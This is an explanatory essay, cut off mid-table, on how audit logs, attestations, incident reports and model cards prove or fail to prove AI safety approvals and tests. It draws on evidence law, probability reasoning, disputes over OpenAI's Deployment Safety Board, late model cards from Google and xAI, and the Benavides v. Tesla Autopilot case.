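# Records as Evidence of AI Oversight: Audit Logs, Attestations and Incident Reports

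## What a record of a safety act is, and what it can prove

A safety-relevant act is one that bears on whether an AI system is safe to build or run. For example, a manager approves the release of a new model, an operator shuts a system down, or a test team runs an evaluation that company policy requires. An employee confirming an action before an AI agent takes it is another example, where an agent is a program that carries out tasks through other software with little supervision. Most such acts leave a written record, such as a ticket, a log entry, a signed form or an email. When a regulator, a court or a customer later asks whether the company did what it promised, nobody can go back and watch the act, so the dispute is about the record.

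These disputes often confuse whether an act counted with whether anyone can show that it took place. Lawyers have long separated the two questions, and their distinctions apply well to AI companies.

Suppose a company's policy gives the head of a division the authority to approve model releases once she has read the test results. She reads them and tells the engineering lead to ship the model, but nobody writes anything down. Validity conditions are the requirements an act must meet to count as that act. Typically, the person with authority must perform the act before the deadline and under the right procedure. Her approval is valid because it met all of the policy's conditions, none of which required a written record. Eighteen months later, she has left the company and the engineering lead only half remembers the conversation, so the company can barely prove that she gave a valid approval.

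Now suppose a deputy with no authority over releases fills in and signs the approval form on the same afternoon. The system stamps the time and stores the form on a server where nobody can alter it. The record is perfect, but it proves that the wrong person approved the release. Better record-keeping makes that defect easier to find, but it cannot make the approval valid.

### Records that prove an act and records that are part of it

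The codified legal systems of continental Europe, which lawyers call civil law, have a rule for the oral approval. *Article 1173 of the French Civil Code*, published in English by French Business Law, provides that forms the law requires for proof or enforceability "have no effect on the validity of contracts". The code also makes writing a condition of validity for some contracts, and lets the parties draw up that writing electronically. A lawyer therefore has to work out which kind of requirement applies before drawing any conclusion from a missing document.

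A safety record can be evidentiary or constitutive. An evidentiary record helps show that an act took place, but the act is valid without it. A rule makes a constitutive record part of the act, so the act does not count without it.

The distinction between an act and its record is old. In a passage on mortgages that survives in the Digest, a sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing, the jurist Gaius explained that people write such agreements down to make them easier to prove. He added that an unwritten agreement still holds if there is other proof, as a marriage does. Roman law in its earlier stages nevertheless relied heavily on outward form. Max-EuP's *Formal Requirements* (2012), an encyclopedia entry on European law, describes how lawyers gradually came to see consent as what matters and formalities as an extra, needed for validity only in some cases. According to the entry,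 modern contract law starts from the principle that a contract needs no particular form, yet ordinary people generally think a contract is valid only if it is in writing. People make the same mistake about safety approvals when they conclude from a missing ticket alone that nobody approved anything.

Sometimes, though, a record is constitutive, meaning that the act has no effect without it. Angkaalaman's *Formal or Solemn Contract*, a short legal glossary entry, gives the example of a gift between living people, which can be void if the parties fail to put it in the public instrument that the law requires. Similarly, a sample clause at Trans-Lex, a collection of transnational commercial law, makes an oral purchase order effective only once someone confirms it in writing, with the signature of an authorised person and the company stamp. A constitutive record can also have validity conditions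 of its own, since a written confirmation signed by the wrong person would fail too.

A company can choose whether a record is a condition of an act's validity or only proof that the act took place. Slovenian law gives contracting parties the same choice. They may agree that their contract is invalid without a special form, but if they wanted the form only as proof, the contract is valid without it. Suppose an AI company's release policy reads "no model ships until the approver has signed the release form". Then the Thursday conversation was not an approval, and the engineering lead shipped an unapproved model. If the policy instead reads "the approver decides on releases, and the release team files a record of the decision", the approval was valid and the release team failed to file the record. The first breach is much more serious, though only the policy's wording separates the two. Many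 policies will be less clear than either wording, and then the company and its critics can argue in good faith about whether the act was invalid or merely undocumented.

A constitutive record must have existed, but it need not survive. If the head of the division signed the form and someone later deleted it, her approval was still valid from the moment she signed, but the company now has to prove that she signed it.

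### Audit logs, attestations and incident reports

The records that companies offer as proof of oversight differ in who writes them, when, and what the writer is claiming.

An audit log is a time-ordered record of events, kept so that others can check what happened. Software usually writes each entry at the moment of the event or very soon after. A typical entry records only that a particular operation ran at a particular time under a particular account. In the Thursday example, a log might show that the division head's account opened the test report at 15:10 and that the release job started at 17:02. Those entries support her story, but none covers the conversation in between.

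An attestation is a statement, often signed, by an identified person, organisation or machine that something is so. People usually make one at the time of the act or afterwards, and it can cover matters that no log would capture. The division head could sign a statement on Friday morning that she had read the results and approved the release. Its value as evidence depends on what she knew and whether she was truthful. A valid signature shows who made the statement but doesn't show that it is correct.

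An incident report is an account of a harmful or unexpected event, given to an authority, an affected party or the public. The organisation involved or an investigator writes it after the event, sometimes months later, and normally describes a sequence of events and their cause as well as single facts. If the released model went on to harm someone, the company might write in its report that "the head of the division approved the release after reviewing the test results". The writer would be reconstructing the approval from other sources, already knowing that the model had caused harm.

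Logs are the most neutral of these records for many purposes, but an accurate entry can still leave out what makes an act valid. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft design for governing networks of AI agents, point out that audit logs may show calls, the requests that one program sends to another, without recording which authority permitted them. They separate authentication, which identifies an actor, from authority, which determines what the actor may do. Like the deputy's form, a log line with his account name identifies him without settling whether he had authority. This problem gets worse when one agent hands a task to another, because an investigator may have a record of every call and still be unable to tell which actions belonged to which delegation. Sharma and Shah propose attaching to each action an identifier for the delegation, a link to its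 parent and the original purpose. They assess the design only conceptually, so whether it would work in a large system is an open question.

A log can have integrity, meaning nobody has altered its entries, and still be incomplete because some relevant events were never recorded.

### When a court will accept a record

The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which control what federal judges may let a jury hear, set out fairly precisely when a record can stand in for the person who made it. They start from the rule that courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. The drafting committee explained in notes, which the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2021) reprints, that a witness should ideally testify under oath, in front of the people deciding the facts, and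 subject to cross-examination. An absent writer does none of this.

The division head's oral instruction to ship the model is probably not hearsay under these rules. The committee noted that a statement is not hearsay if its only significance is that someone made it, which covers words that themselves affect the parties' legal rights. Giving the instruction was the approval, so the engineering lead could testify to having heard it. Someone who wrote "release approved Thursday" in a project diary, by contrast, was asserting that something had happened, so a party who wants to use the diary to prove the approval needs an exception to the hearsay rule.

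The usual hearsay exception is Rule 803(6), which covers business records. The record must have been made at or near the time of the event, by someone with knowledge of it or from information that person supplied. An organisation must have kept the record in the course of a regularly conducted activity, and making such records must have been a regular practice of that activity. The custodian or another qualified witness must show all this, either in testimony or by written certification. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that the source of the information, or the way the record was prepared, indicates a lack of trustworthiness. A release ticket that the team files on the day of every launch should qualify, but one created a month later, after a letter from a regulator, would have trouble meeting the timing requirement and probably the trustworthiness requirement too.

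The committee listed several reasons that lawyers have given for trusting routine records: systematic checking, habits of precision that come from regularity, the business's own reliance on the records, and a duty of accuracy that comes with the job. If the person supplying the information has no such duty, these reasons no longer apply. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York court refused to admit a police report that contained a bystander's information. The officer wrote it down as part of his job, but the bystander was under no duty to anybody. An AI company's incident file that repeats a customer's complaint has the same weakness, however carefully the staff copied the complaint.

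The writer's motive can also matter, though the law on this is less clear. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train had hit a car at a level crossing, and the railway's trustees offered the accident report of the train's engineer, who had since died. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because the report was for use in litigation, not in running a railway. The appeals court had gone further, describing the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The drafting committee was uneasy about making motive a test, since courts had never excluded records merely for being self-serving, and it quoted a dissenting judge who thought the test would exclude almost any grocer's account book. Some later courts accepted accident reports that a statute required, reasoning that the writer did not have the lawsuit in mind. The committee settled on admitting routine records by default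 and letting judges exclude untrustworthy ones.

The hearsay rules make it easier to use an AI company's incident report against the company than in its defence. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement by a party, or by its employee on a matter within the employee's job, is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against that party. People suing the company can therefore use its report without relying on the business records exception. If the company offers the same report in its own defence, it needs an exception, and *Palmer v. Hoffman* may be an obstacle.

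Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement does not by itself establish the speaker's authority to make it. The committee took a similar position on marriage and baptism certificates under Rule 803(12). If the signer is not a public official, a party must separately prove that the signer had authority to perform the ceremony and did make the certificate. So an approval form with "authorised approver" printed under the signature needs separate evidence of the signer's authority, such as the policy or letter that appointed them.

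The rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so a log line that a program writes on its own is not a statement, and the hearsay rule does not cover it. An opponent would do better to question whether the software worked and who could change its output. An entry made when a person clicks "approve" is harder to classify, since the click may well be that person's assertion or the act of approval itself.

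A judge who admits a record decides only that the jury may consider it, and the jury may still disbelieve all of it.

### When a missing record counts

Rule 803(7) covers the opposite situation, in which a party wants to prove that something did not happen. The party may do so by showing that the business records do not mention it, provided that the organisation regularly kept records of such matters and the opponent does not show a lack of trustworthiness. The committee wrote that a record's failure to mention a matter it would ordinarily mention is "satisfactory evidence of its nonexistence". It thought such evidence was probably not hearsay, but wrote the rule to settle the question.

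A missing record can be evidence that something did not happen. UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* describes an employee accused of stealing from a shop, where the lack of a sales receipt can prove that the employee never rang up the item. In vLex's *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records*, the defendant is accused of stealing a rental car, and a witness testifies that a search of the company's computer showed no rental for the period. Teaching material from Indiana University adds that the party probably has to show that the record would regularly include the kind of matter omitted. A shop's till records every sale, so a missing entry is evidence that no sale was rung up, but it is not evidence that two managers never discussed a model release, because a till doesn't record conversations.

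Rule 803(10), the parallel rule for public records, requires the party to show that a diligent search found nothing. vLex's *§ 33.13 Absence of Public Records* singles out this condition as a difference from the rule for business records. The committee noted that the missing record may itself be the point in dispute, as when a company is accused of failing to file a document that securities law requires. When a record is constitutive, proving that nobody ever made it proves that the act was invalid, without any inference about an unrecorded event.

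The post from the UNC School of Government also gives an example of how this reasoning fails. Its writer searched for North Carolina criminal appeals that cited either rule and found none. By the logic of the rules, this would mean that nobody uses them in the state's criminal courts, but the writer remembered using both in practice. Appeal decisions record only what lawyers disputed on appeal, so they don't show when a rule was used without dispute.

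US courts can do more than draw an inference when a party has lost electronic evidence it had a duty to keep, as discussed below with the Tesla crash litigation.

However, the law has long presumed that officials do their duty. In England and Wales, once someone proves that an official act took place, courts presume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that the act complied with the necessary formalities and that the person who did it was properly appointed. English courts have applied related presumptions to the order of business transactions and to mechanical devices that normally work. In the United States, the presumption of regularity is mainly a reason for judges to defer to the executive branch about its motives and internal processes. The drafting committee similarly justified admitting public records on the assumption that officials will perform their duties properly.

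Suppose a government inspector had to check a machine before signing a permit, and the file contains the signed permit but no note of the check. The missing note suggests that no check took place, while the presumption that officials do their duty suggests that one did. Which should prevail depends on the habits of that office. If its inspectors always write up their checks, a dutiful inspector would have left a note, so the presumption strengthens the inference that no check took place.

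An AI company would have trouble relying on this presumption. Its managers are not public officials. Even if the English rule covered them, someone would have to prove that they gave an approval before a court could presume that they had the authority to give it and followed the required formalities.

### How far a missing record should lower belief

Probability makes the point about habits exact. Suppose an auditor starts out 90% confident that a particular approval took place, then searches the files and finds no record of it. Assume also that an approval that never happened leaves no record.

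In 1,000 cases like this one, the approval would have happened in 900. If 95% of real approvals leave a record, 45 of those 900 leave none, and neither do the 100 cases without an approval. An auditor who finds no record is therefore looking at one of 145 cases, and the approval happened in 45 of them. The auditor's belief that it happened should fall from 90% to 45/145, or about 31%.

If only 40% of real approvals leave a record, 540 of the 900 leave none. Adding the other 100 cases gives 640 without a record, and approval took place in 540 of them, or 84%. The same empty search has lowered belief only slightly, from 90% to 84%.

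In general, if *p* is the belief before the search and *r* is the share of real approvals that leave a record, the belief after finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*).

A missing record is stronger evidence that a safety act didn't happen when such acts are recorded more reliably. If an auditor starts out 90% confident that the act took place, about 89% of such acts must normally be recorded for an empty search to lower that confidence to 50%. An auditor who presumes that people do their duty starts with higher confidence, so the same empty search leaves them more confident that the act took place.

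| Belief before the search | After finding nothing, if 95% of approvals leave a record | After finding nothing, if 40% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 38% |
| 90% | 31% | 84% |
| 99% | 83% | 98% |

Someone who starts out 99% sure that an approval happened can find no record of it in a well-run office and remain fairly confident that it did, while a sceptic who starts at 50% will be nearly sure that it didn't. Both are reasoning correctly from different views of the company, and the empty file isn't enough to settle which view is right.

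The calculation also shows why a thorough search matters. If the auditor's search misses one existing record in five, the chance of finding nothing after a real approval rises from 5% to 24%, even when 95% of approvals are recorded, and belief that the approval happened falls only to 68%. A hurried search can therefore make an undocumented approval look more plausible than it is.

It is generous to assume that an approval that never happened leaves no record, because people do fill in forms after the fact. If one in five of the approvals that never happened had a false record, finding no record would leave belief that the approval happened at 36% instead of 31%, a minor change. The larger loss is that a record in the file would no longer be conclusive. It would support a belief of about 98% when the recording rate is 95%.

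The hardest number to get is the recording rate. An auditor can estimate it by collecting approvals that another source confirms, such as emails or calendar entries, and counting how many also appear in the approval system. If 38 out of 40 do, the estimate is 95%. But that is an average over ordinary weeks, and people probably skip the form more often when a launch is late and everyone is in one room, which is also when a dispute about the approval is most likely to arise. If the rate on such days is nearer 40%, the probability that the Thursday approval took place is 84%, not the 31% that the company's average would give.

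## Approvals and test reports that could not be produced: OpenAI, Google and xAI

In 2022 and 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, came to doubt what their chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling them, including about safety approvals. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose directors oversaw the business that built and sold the models. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, later testified in court that she had believed this structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

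### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

The approvals came from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a committee separate from OpenAI's board of directors. OpenAI ran it jointly with Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in the company in 2023. The DSB reviewed new models and new features for existing models before they went to users.

Like other approvals, a DSB approval was therefore valid only if it came from the committee, covered the particular model or feature, and preceded the release. Approval after launch would not have made the launch compliant.

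Because the committee was joint, its decisions should have left records at both companies. Microsoft's copies would be an independent record, meaning one kept by someone the audited party does not control. Microsoft was not neutral, since it was an investor and had products that depended on the approvals, but OpenAI's staff could not edit or delete its files. An approval missing from OpenAI's files might be in Microsoft's, and if neither company had a record of it, the case that nobody gave it would be much stronger.

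### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told the directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one. The account comes from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. The news item *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from the book.

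The summary gives Toner's conclusion but not how she reached it, and the strength of the evidence depends on that. If she asked for the committee's approval documents and received only one, she would have had good reason to conclude that the committee never approved the other two. Two large companies set up the committee to approve releases, so it would be expected to write its decisions down. A director asking for named documents is also much more likely to get them than a journalist or a member of the public, since staff would know where to look and would have little excuse for not answering.

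The one document that was found would strengthen the case. An empty folder might mean that the committee never kept written approvals or that somebody looked in the wrong folder. Finding one approval out of three makes both explanations less likely, because it shows that the committee recorded at least some approvals and that the search covered the place where it kept them. The situation is close to that of the well-run office in the earlier example, where an empty search lowered an auditor's confidence from 90% to 31%.

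If Toner instead heard about the approvals from a committee member, then no document was missing, as far as anyone knows. The evidence would be that person's memory, and its value would depend on whether they had attended the relevant meetings.

There are innocent explanations for a gap like this one:

- The committee could have approved all three enhancements in a single decision filed under one name.
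- It could have agreed to two of them in a meeting without anyone writing it down.
- It could have approved them subject to conditions, which Altman understood as approval and other people did not.

A director could check all of these fairly quickly by reading the one approval in full and asking two or three committee members what they remembered.

Even if the committee never approved the other two enhancements, Altman did not necessarily lie. His statement was an attestation, and he may have been misinformed. The DSB's files could show whether he was right, but not what he said or believed. Minutes of the directors' meeting, or the memories of the people present, would be evidence of what he said. Establishing what he believed would require knowing what his staff had told him beforehand. If a manager had told him that all three enhancements had been approved, he passed on an error in good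 faith.

Toner took the harsher view, accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty in an interview that Fortune (2024) covered. She was well placed to hear what he told the directors, but she had also helped to remove him and had resigned when he came back, so she was not a neutral witness.

### The test in India

Hagey also writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman did not mention the test to the directors. According to Windows Central's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

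In this case nobody had claimed that an approval existed. The directors didn't know there was anything to approve, so they had no reason to search the committee's files. Searching them wouldn't have revealed the test, because a test that bypasses the committee leaves no entry in them.

Comparing two records kept for different purposes can catch such a test. Microsoft must have had some record of where the model was running, if only for maintenance. Comparing that record with the committee's approvals would have shown a deployment with no matching approval. Accountants routinely do this with invoices and bank statements, and call it reconciliation. OpenAI's directors instead learned of the test because an employee happened to mention it.

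Altman's silence at the meeting suggests concealment only if he already knew about the test and had reason to think the directors would want to hear about it. His attendance doesn't show when he found out about the test.

Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling them (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, 2026). Her testimony fits the pattern that Toner and McCauley describe, although it concerned communication with the directors and not a missing DSB approval.

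### Whether lawyers exempted a model from review

The best evidence about the DSB comes from a lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. At the trial in Oakland in May 2026, jurors watched a video deposition (testimony given under oath before the trial) of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

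*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), drawing on coverage in The Verge, reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no".

Exempting a model from review is a safety-relevant act, and the exemption can be invalid. Lawyers might advise that the committee's rules don't cover a particular model, which is an interpretation of the rules. They might also try to waive a review that the rules require, which they could do only if the rules gave them that power. So even a genuine email from the legal team might not have entitled OpenAI to skip the review.

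Murati's account closely matches part of a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and then the chief scientist, wrote in 2023 and sent to the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever thought they should fire Altman. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

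Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever about the memo in October 2025, and a forum user posted part of the record as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him where the section on the DSB had come from. Sutskever confirmed that Murati had supplied all the screenshots in it and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. When Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he said he didn't know. He also said he had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but now realised he had known it only second-hand.

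He did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

It helps to separate the claims in this dispute, because different people would know whether each one is true.

| Claim | Who would know at first hand | What Murati and Sutskever could offer |
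|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the lawyers had exempted the model | Altman and Murati | Murati's sworn testimony that he did |
| The lawyers had given no exemption | Kwon and the legal team | Murati disbelieved Altman, and Sutskever relied on Murati |
| The model skipped the DSB | The DSB's members | Sutskever did not know |
| Altman knew that his statement was false | Altman | Murati's opinion that he was not telling the truth |

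Murati's evidence on the first claim is strong because she took part in the conversation and testified under penalty of perjury. Kwon is the obvious witness on the second, and his answer, or an email he wrote at the time, would be stronger evidence than anything in Sutskever's memo.

The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. If Murati doubted that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, she could have sent it to the DSB anyway. Altman's statement would then have been false, but the review would still have taken place. The committee's own entry for GPT-4 Turbo, if it made one, would show whether the review took place.

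Sutskever's memo does not independently confirm Murati's testimony about the DSB, because everything he knew about the episode came from her. He had relied on her for other parts of the memo as well. He wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, and under questioning he said that Murati had told him this after a conversation with a colleague, Brad Lightcap. He did not check with Lightcap, and said that he had fully believed her.

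The memo named people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever didn't know whether the directors had followed up, and he didn't recall discussing it with them. He said that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation," and an auditor should treat such a memo the same way. Sutskever attributed the haste of the whole process to the board's inexperience.

Screenshots are better evidence than recollection because they record what people wrote at the time. But someone chose which messages to include, and a reader of the memo couldn't see the messages before and after them. In the terms used for logs, a screenshot can have integrity without being complete.

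It is especially hard to establish that legal advice was never given. Lawyers often advise orally, so a missing exemption letter is weak evidence that they gave no exemption. Attorney–client privilege also usually lets clients keep their lawyers' confidential advice out of court, so a letter that one side never produces may still exist. At Sutskever's deposition, his own lawyer cited privilege several times when she told him not to answer.

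Under the hearsay rules, Murati could repeat Altman's remark because Musk was offering it against Altman. Sutskever's memo probably wouldn't qualify as a business record if Musk offered it to prove what happened at the DSB. He wrote it once, at the directors' request, with Altman's dismissal in mind, so it resembles the railway's accident report more than a routine ticket. A court could still admit it to explain why the directors acted, because its accuracy wouldn't matter for that purpose.

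Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, also asked about the episode when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That is sensible, because a committee that reviews models before release is useless if people may skip it and defend the decision afterward by showing that the model was safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, so his testimony adds no evidence that the model went unreviewed.

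Press reports of a trial are also records, and they contain mistakes. Khaleej Times reported Murati's testimony that Altman was "creating chaos" among executives. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributed the same phrase to her but said she was describing Musk. The first version is almost certainly right, because Khaleej Times also quoted her complaint about "Sam" telling different people opposite things. Anyone with access to the recording of her testimony can correct this error, but nobody seems to have recorded the conversation about the exemption.

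### The answers from Altman and OpenAI

Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman paused and said, "I think so." When Molo asked whether he had misled people he worked with, Altman eventually answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". These answers don't address the three enhancements or GPT-4 Turbo, but the questions were general, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of a specific denial as an admission.

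OpenAI's lawyers had more success challenging the quality of the evidence. By questioning Sutskever, Eddy established that the author of the most detailed written accusation had not checked it with the person whose opinion it was about. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. That might help explain his concessions, though he conceded nothing about his opinion of Altman's conduct at the time.

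Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, but she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him. This makes it harder to dismiss her testimony as the product of a campaign against him, and it suggests that she didn't consider the episode a sufficient reason to remove him. She now runs her own AI company, which gives her some interest in a rival's reputation.

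After Altman's return, a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his removal. Its lawyers interviewed Sutskever. He told Eddy that he had no reason to doubt the independence of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, but that he had been too distant from the process to judge the investigation itself. Investigators hired by a company can normally question its staff and read its internal files, so WilmerHale was much better placed than Sutskever to find out what the DSB had approved. A written finding on the three enhancements, with supporting documents, would be better evidence than any of the testimony.

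The trial produced no such finding. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift towards profit, so jurors could reject it whatever they thought about the DSB.

### A document that exists and never reaches the file

Sutskever sent his memo to the directors by a form of disappearing email because he was worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions with the directors, "would just find a way to make them disappear". The memo survived, and lawyers marked it as Exhibit 19. But someone who searched only the directors' inboxes a year later might have found nothing and wrongly concluded that nobody had sent them a written complaint.

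The recording rate an auditor needs is the share of acts whose records still exist at the time of the search. If people write down every approval but delete half of those records within a year, an auditor who estimates the rate from last month's files will overestimate how strongly a missing older record suggests that the approval never happened.

A second memo was about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Molo complained at the deposition that nobody had given it to him. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Musk's side had known about the memo and had never asked for it. Molo said he would take the matter to the court. Nobody disputed that the memo existed, and Sutskever had testified that his lawyers had a copy.

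For months, Musk's lawyers had no copy of a document that another law firm had in its files. Someone who wants to draw a conclusion from a missing record should first find out whether anybody asked for it in words that covered it. A request for the DSB's approval of a named enhancement to GPT-4 is much harder to misunderstand than a request for "documents about safety", which invites an argument about scope.

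### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Members of the public usually can't request a company's internal documents, so they see only what it publishes. For AI models, this is usually a model card, a document in which the developer describes what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. For the most capable models, readers also expect the card to cover safety tests, such as tests of whether the model gives dangerous help with weapons.

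In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI, Musk's AI company, released Grok 4. Both companies published the model cards only later, so at release outsiders had no card to consult about whether the companies had tested the models for dangerous abilities.

Anyone can look at a company's website and see that there is no card, but a missing card is weak evidence for the more interesting claim that the company had not done the tests.

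A missing card would be strong evidence of unfinished testing only if companies that had finished their tests almost always published a card by launch day. But engineers can finish testing days before a launch, while writing, editing and legally reviewing the card takes weeks. Managers facing a competitor's release may decide to launch the model without waiting for the card. The company may also regard the first version as a preview and intend to publish once the product is final. In all these cases, the company could have a full set of test reports internally.

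A company might also stay quiet because the results were bad. If publishing good results helps sales and has few drawbacks, customers have some reason to be suspicious of a company that has results and doesn't publish them. But a company with good results might also delay if they are slow to write up, or if they would help competitors or people looking for ways to misuse the model. And if the results were bad, the company did run tests, contrary to the claim that it ran none.

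An outsider who began 90% confident that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro should therefore have lowered that figure only a little on launch day. One who seriously doubted that xAI had tested its model would have had no reason to drop those doubts. For each company, the public records on launch day were consistent both with its having tested its model and with its not having done so.

If a company publishes a card with test results some weeks after a release, readers learn that it had tested something by the date of publication, but not that it ran the tests before the release. To show that, the card would need to give the dates of the tests and identify the version of the model tested, because developers often change a model between testing and launch. Customers may learn little about the product they are using from a card that accurately reports a good score on an earlier version.

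The people who write a late card also know how the model has behaved in public, so, like the writers of an incident report, they can choose what to emphasise in light of what has gone wrong. The best check would be an outside tester who could use its own dated records to confirm that it received the model before launch and when it reported its results.

A late model card is itself a breach if the company had to publish its test results by the release date, and internal files showing that it ran the tests don't change that. If the company only had to test the model before release, the card serves as evidence of testing, and internal files can still prove compliance. Governments have begun to make publication a legal duty, as covered below with the laws for frontier AI developers.

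### Comparing the two gaps

The missing approvals at OpenAI are harder to verify than the missing test reports at Google and xAI, but they would be stronger evidence that a step was skipped. Almost everything known about the three enhancements comes from insiders, through a journalist's book, and some of those insiders had fallen out with Altman. If their account is right, someone with access learned that the committee responsible for approving releases had approved only one of the three, and the other two approvals probably never happened. The gap in test reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 is beyond dispute, but an outsider can infer very little from it about whether anyone ran the tests.

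Most of this difference comes from access. A regulator or an auditor could put an outsider's question about Grok 4 on the same footing as Toner's by asking xAI for its safety test reports dated before the launch. If xAI produced them, the missing card would turn out to have been a delay in publishing. If it could not, the inference that nobody ran the tests would be strong, probably stronger than in the OpenAI case, because a company facing a regulator has strong reason to search hard.

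The inference from a missing card also depends on the developer's publication practice, which outsiders can measure without anyone's cooperation by comparing each model's release date with the date of its card. One more missing card means little if the developer's cards appear months late or not at all. But if a developer publishes cards on launch day for ten models in a row and then releases an eleventh without one, people should ask what was different about the eleventh.

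## Missing crash data in court: Benavides v. Tesla

A company can fail to find its own records even when a lawsuit gives it good reason to search carefully. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla told the plaintiffs and then a judge that it did not have the most important recording of the crash. It later admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within the lane and controls the car's speed. He had pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, overriding the 45 mph limit that the system applies on such roads. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a stop sign at a T-junction. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel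 Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out these facts, which the two sides did not materially dispute.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee, who had settled separately and was not a defendant, 67% at fault. According to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), jurors set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million.

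Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla thought it owed only $172 million because it read a pre-trial agreement as capping punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation. The plaintiffs read the cap as a multiple of all the compensation, which would leave the award unchanged. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), which said Tesla was expected to appeal.

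### What the car recorded about its driver and the road

Autopilot is a "Level 2" system, which means the driver must watch the road and stay in control even while the software steers. The car keeps a log that can help show whether the driver is doing so.

The 2019 Model S checked for the driver's hands on the steering wheel and sounded warnings when it did not detect them. It had no camera-based check on whether the driver was paying attention. Too many warnings led to a "strikeout", which locked the driver out of Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final drive he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and was one warning away from another strikeout.

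These entries are good evidence of poor supervision because the car's software routinely wrote them as events happened. They also show that Tesla had a record of the problem. The plaintiffs used them to argue that the car's monitoring was too weak, but they fit Tesla's argument that McGee was a reckless driver just as well.

The log is a much worse guide to the last moments before the crash. Tesla's post-trial *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) states that the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the final twenty seconds, and argues that he was therefore in control of the car. But he was looking for his phone, and he told the 911 operator that he had been looking down. The log entries were accurate, but someone reading only them could conclude that he was supervising properly. Similarly, a log of employees clicking "approve" on an AI agent's actions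 doesn't show whether they read what they were approving.

The car also recorded what it detected on the road. The distances below come from the trial video and the plaintiffs' claim about the radar data. The timing of the abort was undisputed, and the other times assume a steady 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second.

| Event | Distance from the object | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
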